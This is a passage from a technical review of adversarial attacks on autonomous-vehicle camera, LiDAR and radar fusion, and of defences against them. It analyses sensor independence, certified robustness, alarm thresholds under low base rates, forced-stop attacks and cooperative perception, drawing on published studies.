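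*Cross-Modal Phantom* goes further and proposes an attack that fakes the data of both sensors, by projecting an infrared pattern for the camera and injecting matching points into the LiDAR data. The researchers simulated the attack and did not build the hardware. They pasted images of cars and pedestrians into 400 KITTI scenes and added clusters of laser points at the same positions, 20 to 40 metres ahead. The model reported the false object in 342 scenes, or 85.5 per cent (88 per cent for cars and 83 per cent for pedestrians).

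The camera images may have contributed nothing to this result. *Cross-Modal Phantom* describes a fusion design that attaches image features to the laser points before a network called PointPillars processes them. But the original PointPillars uses only LiDAR, and Hallyburton and colleagues list it as a LiDAR-only model. The paper does not explain how the tested version used image features, and it reports no test with the false points alone or the false image alone. The researchers took the false objects from other real scenes, so a LiDAR-only model might well detect them. The 85.5 per cent could then mostly reflect how well PointPillars detects normal cars and pedestrians.

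Running the same scenes with only the points, with only the image, and with the two in different places would show whether the result depends on fooling both sensors. If the success rate stayed near 85 per cent without the image, the result would be evidence about LiDAR rather than fusion.

The experiment also had no explicit check. The false objects would probably have passed one that compared positions. But the researchers added laser points without removing the real ones behind them, so some pulses would seem to have passed through a solid car. A test for this might raise an alarm, although Hallyburton and colleagues found one such test ineffective against false objects 30 metres away.

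### How closely the false signals must match

On a real road, the attacker would have to keep both false signals aligned while the car moved. Khan and colleagues assume the signals must match to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. If the car is turning at 10 degrees per second and one signal is 50 milliseconds late, the view turns by half a degree in that time, which shifts the object by about 9 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels. For a pedestrian 25 pixels wide, the intersection over union falls to about 0.48, just below a threshold of 0.5. For the back of a car, 90 pixels wide, it stays above 0.8.

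The hardware also limits the attacker. Car cameras usually have filters that block most infrared light, so the attacker needs a powerful beam, but too much light saturates the sensor and spoils the pattern. For LiDAR, a timing error of one nanosecond moves a false point by 15 centimetres. Hallyburton and colleagues found that random clusters of points worked about as well as the outline of a car, so precise timing matters less.

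Active attacks on radar are even harder. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier ones required either synchronisation to less than a nanosecond or a device at a fixed distance and angle from the radar, so researchers connected their device to the radar by cable or kept both stationary. Zhu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to keep separate attacks on all three sensors synchronised for long enough, so they used boards that only reflect signals.

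The difficulty of the attack also depends on how much error the check tolerates. Many genuine objects in the CATS-V2V recordings did not reach an intersection over union of 0.5. A designer might lower the threshold to 0.3 to accept more of them, but the check would then also accept the false pedestrian that arrived 50 milliseconds late. More accurate calibration and timing would let the designer keep a stricter threshold without rejecting so many genuine objects.

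## Estimating how independent the sensors are

Extra sensors help only if an attacker cannot fool them all at once. Designers can prove how many sensors giving false readings a system will tolerate, but they still have to judge how many could fail together, which depends on what the sensors have in common.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Suppose n channels measure the same quantity, such as a car's speed, and an attacker controls at most f of them. If n is greater than f, at least one uncompromised channel will contradict a false reading. If n is greater than 2f, the uncompromised channels are in the majority and can outvote the false ones. Two sensors are therefore enough to expose one false reading, and three are enough to correct it. The designer has to count n separately for each thing the system reports, and for the colour of a traffic light n may be only 1.

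A disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault. If a camera puts a car at 25 metres and LiDAR puts it at 20, either reading could be false. The software receives the same two numbers whichever sensor is wrong, so it can't identify the faulty one from those numbers alone. It needs a third channel or other evidence, such as that one of the sensors is much harder to attack.

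These rules assume that readings from uncompromised sensors match exactly, but real readings never do. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, 2014) allows for noise by turning each reading into an interval. If the manufacturer guarantees an error of at most δ, the interval extends δ to either side of the reading, plus an allowance for timing errors. The method assumes that an uncompromised sensor's interval always contains the true value. This assumption fails if the sensor ever exceeds its stated error. Unlike the disagreement scores described earlier, the method does not need the errors to follow a normal distribution.

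The team combines the intervals using Marzullo's 1990 algorithm, which returns the range between the lowest and highest points that lie in at least n − f intervals. The system then discards any sensor whose interval lies completely outside this fused range.

Here is an example with three sensors and f = 1, so a point must lie in at least two intervals. The true speed is 10 miles per hour. The interval widths of 0.2, 1 and 2 miles per hour come from a robot in the 2014 study, but the readings are invented:

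| Case | Wheel sensor | GPS | Camera | Fused range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 9.9–10.1 | 9.7–10.7 | 8.4–10.4 | 9.7–10.4 |
| Crude false camera reading | 9.9–10.1 | 9.7–10.7 | 14–16 | 9.9–10.1 |
| Careful false wheel reading | 8.4–8.6 | 9.7–10.7 | 8.4–10.4 | 8.4–10.4 |
| False wheel and camera readings | 13.9–14.1 | 9.7–10.7 | 13–15 | 13.9–14.1 |

The crude attack fails because the camera's interval lies outside the fused range, so the system discards it. The careful attack escapes detection because its interval overlaps the camera's uncompromised interval. The fused range still contains the true speed, but it is 2 miles per hour wide instead of 0.7. When the attacker controls two sensors, the algorithm's assumption no longer holds, and the system discards the GPS, the only uncompromised sensor left.

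The fused range contains the true value if the attacker controls at most f sensors and f is less than half of n. If f is less than a third of n, the range is also no wider than the interval of at least one uncompromised sensor. Ivanov and colleagues proved that an attacker gains nothing in the worst case by taking over the least precise sensors, but may gain a lot by taking over the most precise ones, so a designer with a limited budget should protect the precise sensors first.

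The careful attacker in the example also has to know the camera's reading before sending the false one. This is possible on many vehicles because the sensors share a network and can receive each other's messages. The researchers simulated robots in a convoy that had to stay between 9.5 and 10.5 miles per hour, with one of four sensors under attack. When the least precise sensors transmitted first, the fused range went above the upper limit in 17.4 per cent of runs. This happened in 5.7 per cent of runs when the order was random, and never when the most precise sensors transmitted first.

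The shared network may be a weak point. *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, a longer version of the work, assumes that a hardware gateway stops a compromised sensor from sending messages in another sensor's name. An attacker who got past the gateway might be able to falsify every reading, however many sensors the vehicle had.

### What a common cause costs

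A common cause is a single event, object or design choice that makes several channels fail together. Suppose an attack fools each of three channels with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the attack fools all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Now suppose that a common cause fools all three with probability 0.05. For each channel's total to stay at 0.1, other causes must fool it with probability q the rest of the time, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1. This makes q about 0.053. The probability that all three fail is then

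0.05 + 0.95q³ ≈ 0.0501

The joint probability of about 0.05 is roughly 50 times that for independent channels, although testing any one channel alone would give the same result in both cases. Adding a fourth channel exposed to the same cause would leave the joint probability at about 0.05. Halving the probability of the common cause, while keeping each channel's total at 0.1, would cut the joint probability to about 0.025.

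The common cause has a smaller effect on a majority vote. A vote can go wrong when at least two of the three channels fail, which has a probability of 0.028 if they fail independently and about 0.058 with the common cause. A disagreement alarm misses the attack only if all three channels fail in matching ways. With independent channels, the alarm is therefore much less likely to fail than a vote, but it also depends much more on that independence.

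### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Separate development does not guarantee independent failures. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method in which several teams write the same program and a vote decides between the results. The method's expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently.

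Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran the programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the others were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

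If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, independence gives these probabilities for a single input:

P(none fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [p₁ / (1 − p₁) + … + p₂₇ / (1 − p₂₇)]

Subtracting the probabilities of no failures and of exactly one failure from 1 gives the probability that at least two programs fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) uses this to calculate that about 127 of the million inputs should have caused multiple failures. The actual number was 1,255, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

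Some pairs of programs were far from independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a particular program from the University of California also failed on every one of them. If their failures were independent, we would expect the two to fail together about 0.3 times.

The programmers had made similar mistakes without talking to each other. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They warn that their result comes from one small task and does not make the method useless.

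In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and note that the AI models' shared training data may also have contributed. Using different programming languages made little difference.

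Redundancy still helped. Single programs failed 387 times on average, compared with 131 times for a majority vote among three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed in the test.

The programs in both experiments received the same input, whereas a camera and a LiDAR receive different signals. The results therefore do not provide a failure rate for sensors, but they are a good reason to doubt that two recognition models are independent just because different teams built them.

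### Finding what the sensors share

A designer can start with a list of possible common causes and test each one:

| Common cause | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One object that shapes every signal | the altered traffic cone from MSF-ADV | show one altered object to all the sensors and count how often all of them fail |
| Shared optics or light | two cameras behind one windscreen, or two models that use the same image | dirty the glass or change the light, then count joint failures |
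| Shared calibration or clocks | one clock that sets every timestamp | introduce known errors and see whether the check detects them |
| Similar training data | two models that have seen few pedestrians at night | compare the objects each model misses, then retrain one on different data |
| Attacks that transfer between models | two camera models built on the same pre-trained network | design an attack on one model and run it unchanged on the other |

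Li and colleagues point out that many vision systems now rely on the same few pre-trained image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, and inherit their weaknesses. Two products with different names may therefore fail under the same attack, as the similar camera models tested by Chen and colleagues did.

Even without an attacker, sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the accuracy of leading camera and LiDAR models by 5 to 16 percentage points when the models label three-dimensional scenes, according to *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026).

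To measure dependence, testers can divide the joint failure rate by the product of the separate rates:

D = P(all fail) / (p₁ × p₂ × p₃)

Independent channels give a value of 1. In the earlier example with the common cause, D is about 50.

The choice of test scenes strongly affects D. In the road test with metal boards by Zhu and colleagues, the three sensors' separate failure rates multiply to 89 per cent, almost the same as the joint failure rate of 90 per cent, so D is close to 1 even though the boards were clearly a common cause of failure. The boards were present in every frame, so the sensors nearly always failed and there was little variation to compare.

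The dependence appears when the test includes scenes without the boards. If half the frames contain the boards, the sensors' separate failure rates are about 47, 50 and 50 per cent, which gives a product of 12 per cent. All three sensors fail together in 45 per cent of frames, so D is nearly 4. Testers should therefore report both the joint failure rate under each attack and D for a realistic mix of scenes.

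Difficult scenes can also raise D without an attack. Suppose two sensors each miss 1 per cent of nearby pedestrians and 40 per cent of distant ones, and their errors are independent at each distance. If half the pedestrians are distant, each sensor misses 20.5 per cent overall. If their errors were also independent overall, both sensors would miss the same pedestrian 4.2 per cent of the time. They actually do so 8 per cent of the time, the average of 0.01 per cent for nearby pedestrians and 16 per cent for distant ones. Grouping the results by distance, light and weather shows how much of the dependence comes from such conditions. The overall joint rate still matters for safety decisions because the car will encounter distant pedestrians too.

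Testing each sensor separately cannot establish how often both fail in the same attack. If two sensors each fail in 10 per cent of attacks, they could fail together in anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left simultaneous attacks on the camera and radar for future work, so their results do not show how often an attacker could defeat both sensors.

Low joint failure rates also take many trials to confirm. If testers see no joint failure in N independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is no higher than 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a joint failure, and successive frames from one drive are not independent trials. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that experiments cannot justify assuming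 independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. Even a large test cannot estimate the rate for an attack nobody has tried.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit, including one nobody has tried, can change the model's answer.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a certified defence for models with several kinds of input. The method repeatedly picks a small random sample from each input, runs the model on each sample and takes a vote. If an attacker changes only a few elements of the input, many samples contain none of the changed elements, so those votes cannot change.

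In one test, the model recognised emotions from video clips with 108 image frames and 79,380 very short audio frames. Each sample kept 5 image frames and 1,000 audio frames. If an attacker alters 8 frames of each type, about 61 per cent of possible samples contain no altered frame. The attacker can at most switch the other 39 per cent from the leading answer to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if it leads by at least 78 percentage points. The method guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40 per cent of the clips when up to 8 frames of each type were altered.

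With 10 altered frames of each kind, the guarantee covered no clips. The required lead rises to about 93 points, and the researchers drew only 100 samples per clip, which is too few to establish that lead at their chosen confidence level even if every sample agrees. More samples would help but would take longer to process.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model and changes the selected elements in any way, but it covers few elements. In a test on finding the road in colour and depth images of 465,750 pixels each, the samples kept 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels. Once an attacker changes 32 pixels in each image, half of the possible samples contain a changed pixel, and no lead is large enough for the guarantee to hold. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in both images exceeds this limit. Smaller samples would raise the limit but give the model less information.

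*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) certified robustness to a different kind of change, in which a car directly ahead turns by up to 30 degrees either way or its distance varies between 10 and 15 metres. The method adds random noise to the camera image and LiDAR points and uses the median result. It tests small steps of rotation or distance and calculates how much the result could change between them.

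The team tested four models in 62 simulated scenes for each kind of movement, at 95 per cent confidence. The figures show the share of scenes in which the method guaranteed a detection confidence of at least 0.8, or a box with an intersection over union of at least 0.5:

| Model | Rotation, detection | Rotation, box | Distance, detection | Distance, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon, camera only | 76% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
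| SECOND, LiDAR only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs, camera and LiDAR | 50% | 53% | 61% | 48% |
| FocalsConv, camera and LiDAR | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Fusion improved some guarantees, but the two fusion models performed very differently. FocalsConv kept detecting the car at every angle but had no guarantee when the distance changed. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv may depend heavily on image features.

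*COMMIT* covers movements of an ordinary car that both sensors observe, but not a patch, false laser points or an object with an altered shape. The proof also relies on an assumption about how the images change between small steps, and the team checked that assumption by experiment.

A model guaranteed to withstand an attack on either sensor alone can still fail when both are attacked. With the earlier fusion score s = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂ and a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian with camera evidence of 0.9 and LiDAR evidence of 0.8 scores 0.86. Lowering only the camera evidence by 0.5 reduces the score to 0.56, and lowering only the LiDAR evidence by 0.5 reduces it to 0.66, so the model still detects the pedestrian in either case. If an attacker makes both changes, the score falls to 0.36 and the model misses the pedestrian.

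*SAGG* (2026) gives a limit for classifiers that process each channel separately and then add up the results. If changes of size r₁ and r₂ can shift any class's score by at most L₁r₁ and L₂r₂, and the correct class leads by m, the answer is safe when

L₁r₁ + L₂r₂ < m / 2

Each channel alone could use up the whole allowance, so an attacker who changes both must divide it between them.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar point for inputs that combine text and images. It gives a joint guarantee for filters that detect unsafe content, including cases where the text and the image are each harmless but unsafe together. On a test set of such cases, a method based on *MMCert* could not certify any examples, because random samples often lost the combination that made the content unsafe. The joint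 guarantee assumes limits on the number of changed words and the total change to the image, so it does not directly apply to a camera and LiDAR.

Guarantees for whole driving systems are still some way off. *LipSSD* (2026) explains that object detectors are harder to certify than classifiers because they output boxes as well as labels. Formal proofs do not yet work for large detectors, and methods that run the model on many noisy copies may be too slow for a car.

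*MMCert* and *COMMIT* also certify the model's answer rather than a cross-channel alarm. *CrossCert* (2024) comes closer to certifying an alarm. It uses two defended models that read the same image. If the models agree on the clean image, and a proof shows that no patch up to a certain size can change the second model's answer, any such patch that changes the first model's answer must make them disagree. The same reasoning could apply to a camera and a LiDAR, but the designer would need to prove that the LiDAR model's answer stays the same under every attack in question, including an object that alters both signals.

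## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on disagreement

A check that reliably detects disagreement between sensors is of little use if harmless causes often trigger it too. The operator has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate and what to do when it exceeds that limit. Both decisions depend on how often the sensors disagree on genuine scenes.

### Disagreement without an attack

| Cause | Typical disagreement | How long it lasts |
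|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain, snow | the camera misses objects, or LiDAR records points in empty air | minutes to hours |
| Darkness | the camera misses an object that LiDAR detects | all night |
| Glass, wet roads, glossy bodywork | LiDAR pulses bounce away or return from the wrong place | as long as the surface is in view |
| Object as warm as its background | the thermal camera loses it | often minutes, around dawn or dusk |
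| Occlusion | one sensor can see past an obstacle and another cannot | often under a second on a moving car |
| Calibration drift | all the boxes shift in a similar way | until someone recalibrates the sensors |

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) treats the different effects of bad weather on a camera and a LiDAR as an advantage, because the two sensors then make different mistakes. This makes them harder to fool together, but it also tends to cause more false alarms when they are checked against each other. Suppose two sensors each miss 5 per cent of real objects. If their misses are independent, they disagree about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent of real objects, whereas they would never disagree about a real object if they always missed the same ones.

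Few studies measure this everyday disagreement. In the road test with metal boards, the sensors disagreed in 3 to 4 per cent of frames when no boards were present. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) rebuilt the part of LIFE that matches camera objects with LiDAR objects, and found a much higher false positive rate of about 26 per cent, with a true positive rate of about 80 per cent. Either the camera model or the LiDAR model could be wrong about an object, especially a distant one, and each such error could set off the alarm.

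Broken hardware can also cause disagreement. *CATS* (2025), a framework for deciding which vehicles to trust (unrelated to the CATS-V2V dataset), cites a 10 per cent failure rate for LiDAR sensors over ten years. In a fleet of 10,000 cars with one LiDAR each, that is about 100 failures a year. A broken LiDAR may disagree with the camera in nearly every frame until someone replaces it.

### How often an alarm is real

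A car that compares its sensors 10 times a second makes 36,000 comparisons an hour. A false positive rate of 5 per cent would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour, and a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 36. *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022) reports a three-sensor check that detected more than 99.5 per cent of attacks with less than 5 per cent false alarms. A rate close to 5 per cent would still give this car a false alarm about every two seconds.

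If a share π of frames is under attack, and the check has a true positive rate T and a false positive rate F, the share of alarms that are real is

πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Suppose one frame in a million is under attack and the check catches 99 per cent of attacked frames:

| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,800 | 1 in 50,500 |
| 0.1% | 36 | 1 in 1,000 |
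| 0.0001% | 1 in 28 hours | about half |

Catching every attack instead of 99 per cent would hardly change these shares. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that detects intruders in computer systems and concluded that the false alarm rate limits its performance. Anomaly maps contain many false pixels for the same reason.

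The calculation is slightly too pessimistic, because attacked frames usually come in a row. One attacked frame in a million could mean a single five-second attack in about 1,400 hours of driving. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the car would record about 50,000 false alarms in that time and about 50 real ones, all within the five seconds of the attack.

### Waiting for several frames

The software can use this pattern by raising an alarm only when the check fails in two successive frames. If false alarms occur independently in 0.1 per cent of frames, the probability of two in a row is one in a million. The false-alarm rate then drops from 36 an hour to one in 28 hours.

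False alarms caused by fog or a wet road are not independent, however. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives an approximation for the probability that two neural networks both fail, which also works for two successive frames:

P(both) ≈ ρp + p²

Here p is the probability of failure in one frame and ρ is the correlation between failures in the two frames. With p at 0.1 per cent and a correlation of 0.5, the probability that both frames fail is about 0.05 per cent, or 18 false alarms an hour. Waiting for the second frame halves the number of false alarms, whereas it would divide it by 1,000 if the failures were independent. If a camera is misaligned, the correlation is close to 1 and waiting prevents almost no false alarms.

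Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how much extra frames help a different kind of monitor, which uses a LiDAR model's internal features to predict whether the model has missed an object. When set to catch 95 per cent of the frames with a missed object, the monitor also flagged 82.6 per cent of the other frames. Using eight frames, which covered 3.5 seconds, reduced this only to 77.4 per cent. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) likewise found that adding data from earlier moments only slightly improved fault identification.

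A moving car also has little time to wait before acting on a disagreement. At 15 metres per second, braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 16 metres to stop. If its sensors begin to disagree about an object 25 metres ahead, it has 9 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.6 seconds, or six frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software drops the vehicle after nine successive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. It therefore makes sense to set the waiting time by the remaining distance rather than use a fixed number of frames.

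An attacker can also exploit the delay before an alarm. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes simulated attacks in which malware altered the camera images of a car running the Apollo driving software. The car's camera model sometimes missed objects for several frames even without an attack, and the malware kept its interruptions within the 99th percentile of these natural gaps. To make a pedestrian disappear, it typically altered 14 frames, just under a second of video. The paper counted 82.6 per cent of those runs as accidents. An alarm delay long enough to ignore the natural gaps would probably have missed the attack too.

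### Matching the response to the cost

The best threshold depends on the cost of each kind of error. *An Evaluation of the Minimum Expected Cost Metric for Intrusion Detection Systems* describes choosing the point on the ROC curve with the lowest expected cost. In its simplest form, the cost per case is

π(1 − T) · (cost of a missed attack) + (1 − π)F · (cost of a false alarm)

Consider an analyst who searches 1,000 reconnaissance images, 20 of which show a hidden position. Missing one is as bad as 500 needless second looks. Now consider a car that brakes hard at every alarm. One frame in a million is under attack, and missing that attack is as bad as 10,000 needless stops. The following totals are in needless looks for the analyst and needless stops for the car:

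| Check | Analyst, 1,000 images | Car, 1 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Catches 80%, 5% false positives | 2,049 | 52,000 |
| Catches 94%, 20% false positives | 796 | 200,600 |
| Catches 99%, 0.1% false positives | 101 | 1,100 |

The analyst should choose the more sensitive of the two middle checks, but the car would be better off with no check than with either of them. Even the last check would make the car brake hard 36 times an hour, which no passenger would accept and which could cause crashes.

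Such a check can still be useful if the alarm triggers something milder. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a similar problem in computer security, where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. The main options are these:

| Response | Reconnaissance analyst | Moving vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | costs almost nothing, and a pattern of alarms may reveal a misaligned camera | the same, but it does not protect the car on this journey |
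| Take another measurement | photograph the spot from another angle or at another hour | use radar or the next few frames, while there is room to brake |
| Lower confidence | mark the find as doubtful | treat the object as a possible obstacle and leave more space |
| Trust a chosen sensor | rely on the band that suits the background | rely on LiDAR in the dark, which is dangerous if LiDAR is under attack |
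| Slow or stop | delay a strike until someone has checked | slow early, and stop if an object in the car's path remains in doubt |
| Hand over to a person | the normal case | only with enough warning for the person to understand the scene |

When two sensors disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, so a rule for choosing between them needs other information, such as how dark it is. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) recommends relying more on thermal imaging and radar when the camera is impaired. It also suggests alerting passengers if the camera shows a suspicious object, such as black fabric, where LiDAR records few or no points. At 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average, passengers would probably soon ignore the alerts.

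### Forced stops

If a car stops whenever its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it by fooling only one of them. Unlike the adaptive attackers described earlier, who tried to keep the disagreement below the threshold, this attacker tries to exceed it, so a more sensitive check makes the attack more reliable.

Attackers can already force stops on cars without such a check. Yahia and colleagues used mirrors to make a real car stop for an object that was not there. In a scenario tested in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, one car sent false data to another that was turning right. A fake vehicle appeared to cross the victim's path in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way. The simulated malware caused emergency braking in 640 of 851 runs, compared with 3 of 131 when the researchers chose the target, the type of attack and the timing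 at random.

The danger of a needless stop depends on the traffic. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) estimates the rate of vehicle failures by multiplying the rate of perception errors by the probability of being in a dangerous traffic situation. This assumes the two are independent, but an attacker can wait until another car is following closely. In the malware study, carefully timed attacks forced up to 5.1 times as many emergency stops as randomly timed ones when the target was a vehicle, and up to 14.8 times as many when it was a pedestrian.

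Slowing gently at first reduces the harm an attacker can do with a brief disturbance and gives the car time to take another measurement. But an attacker who can sustain the disturbance can still delay the car.

### Dropping the disputed object

A car could avoid forced stops by ignoring objects that only one sensor detects. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests two such designs, assuming that an attacker has tampered with the LiDAR and can alter its data before the driving software receives it.

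Tracking software usually gives each object a score, which rises when a sensor detects the object where expected and falls when a sensor misses it. If a sensor normally detects such an object with probability P, a miss changes the score by ln(1 − P), which is negative. Suppose a false object gains 3 points per frame from LiDAR and loses 2.3 because a camera with a 90 per cent detection rate misses it. Its score rises by 0.7 per frame, so the software eventually accepts it as real.

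The first design, a disagreement monitor, also keeps a separate score for each sensor. In this example, the two scores move 5.3 points further apart each frame. If the limit on the gap is 20 points, the monitor rejects the object in the fourth frame.

The second design, track-level fusion, tracks objects separately with each sensor and then compares the tracks. It also uses the camera image to estimate each object's distance. This helps against frustum attacks, which move an object's laser points along the line of sight.

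Hallyburton and colleagues tested the designs on 36 scenes from KITTI and 135 from nuScenes. The following figures are the shares of scenes that the attack made look more dangerous than they were, with KITTI first:

| Attack on LiDAR | LiDAR only | Ordinary fusion | Disagreement monitor | Track-level fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False object added | 97% / 100% | 56% / 36% | 25% / 22% | 3% / 2% |
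| Recent scans replayed backwards | 36% / 32% | 44% / 23% | 17% / 14% | 14% / 2% |
| Real object moved along the line of sight | 65% / 67% | 60% / 57% | 35% / 41% | 0% / 1% |

According to the paper's introduction, track-level fusion kept safety-critical incidents under 5 per cent for all attacks, but in the detailed results the incident rate was 14 per cent for the backwards replay on KITTI.

The monitor and track-level fusion both failed when the attacker removed a real object from the LiDAR data. On KITTI, this attack made ordinary fusion miss an extra 0.06 objects per frame, compared with 0.42 with the monitor and 0.43 with track-level fusion. The camera still detected many of these objects, but the software discarded those detections because LiDAR had not detected the same objects. The safety figures do not count these misses because they cover only safe scenes that look dangerous.

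The researchers acknowledge that neither design can tell a false object from a real one that has disappeared from one sensor, and that both treat every disputed object as false. For a car, dismissing a real object is usually a worse mistake than reacting to a false one. Keeping disputed objects as possible obstacles would protect a real pedestrian but also let an attacker slow or stop the car with a false object.

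### Switching to another sensor

A car must also know its own position, and many systems estimate it by matching successive LiDAR scans. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed in *D-SLAMSpoof* that a laser can disrupt this matching by adding false walls that seem to move. In a real indoor test, the attack almost always caused a position error of at least 3 metres in three positioning programs. Two of the programs combined LiDAR with inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, but this did not protect them.

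The team's defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the two sources explicitly. It calculates the car's direction and speed from LiDAR and again from inertial sensors, which a laser cannot affect. The disagreement score is

D = w₁ · (direction error) + w₂ · (speed error)

When D passes a threshold, the software discards the LiDAR position and estimates the car's movement from inertial sensors alone. After the attack, it restarts LiDAR positioning and joins the new path to the old one.

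In simulations on two validation sequences, the detector had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.97, and the switch prevented the sudden growth in position error. The real-world trial tested only the attack. Nagata and colleagues say that the weights are hard to set for an unknown route.

Precision would be far lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are much rarer. If a fifth of the test frames were under attack, for example, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate, if one frame in a million were attacked, only about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

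The switch also protects the car only temporarily, because inertial errors accumulate. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which a position error of 0.29 metres could take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. At 15 metres per second, a constant heading error of half a degree produces that much sideways error in just over two seconds. A car without another guide, such as visible lane markings, would have to slow down soon after the switch.

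A false alarm can do damage if it makes a car stop using a good sensor. *Spoofing-Resilient LiDAR-GPS Factor Graph Localization with Chimera Authentication* (2023) describes a car that stops using GPS when GPS conflicts with LiDAR. The check runs once a second, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Over three minutes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰, or 16.5 per cent, if the tests were independent. But successive tests share nine-tenths of their time window, so false alarms will tend to cluster and the true chance is probably lower.

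In tests that combined recorded LiDAR data with simulated GPS, the position error stayed below 5 metres while GPS was genuine. With LiDAR alone, the error grew to 100 metres or more within 200 seconds, so an attacker could use a crude false GPS signal to make the car switch to a worse source. The design limits this risk with an authentication signal every three minutes, which can confirm that GPS is genuine and override the alarm.

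### Asking another vehicle

A nearby car can provide another measurement from a different position. *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*, a 2023 workshop paper by Zhang, Li and colleagues, proposed that cars share their LiDAR scans. If one car detects an obstacle where another finds nothing, the software treats the obstacle as false. It then looks for laser points that belong to no detected object, which may reveal that an attack is hiding something.

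The car's controller avoids only the area that both cars classify as blocked or hidden from view, so its response is more precise than stopping completely. The proof that this area contains every real obstacle applies only where the cars' views overlap.

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on four scenarios in the CARLA simulator, using two cars 20 metres apart. One scenario had no attack, one had a false obstacle, and two had a hidden pedestrian. The detector classified all four correctly, but four scenarios are far too few to estimate a false alarm rate. They also assume that there is at most one attack at a time and that a laser attacker can reach only one car's LiDAR.

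*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* describes a larger test, in which one of the cars sharing data may be falsifying it. The other cars exchange maps of free and occupied space and look for contradictions. The check caught around 90 per cent of the errors caused by the attacks, with a false positive rate below 3 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the false alarms concerned places at least 60 metres from any car sharing genuine data, where a moving car often still has time to measure again. The false positive rate was about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles, because a small map error can cover a large part of a small object.

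In emulated driving scenarios, the check raised the alarm at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. A car moving at 15 metres per second travels 22.5 metres in 1.5 seconds, more than the 16 metres the car in the earlier example needs to stop. The method only works if an honest car with a view of the disputed spot is nearby, so on an empty road the car would have to rely on its own sensors.
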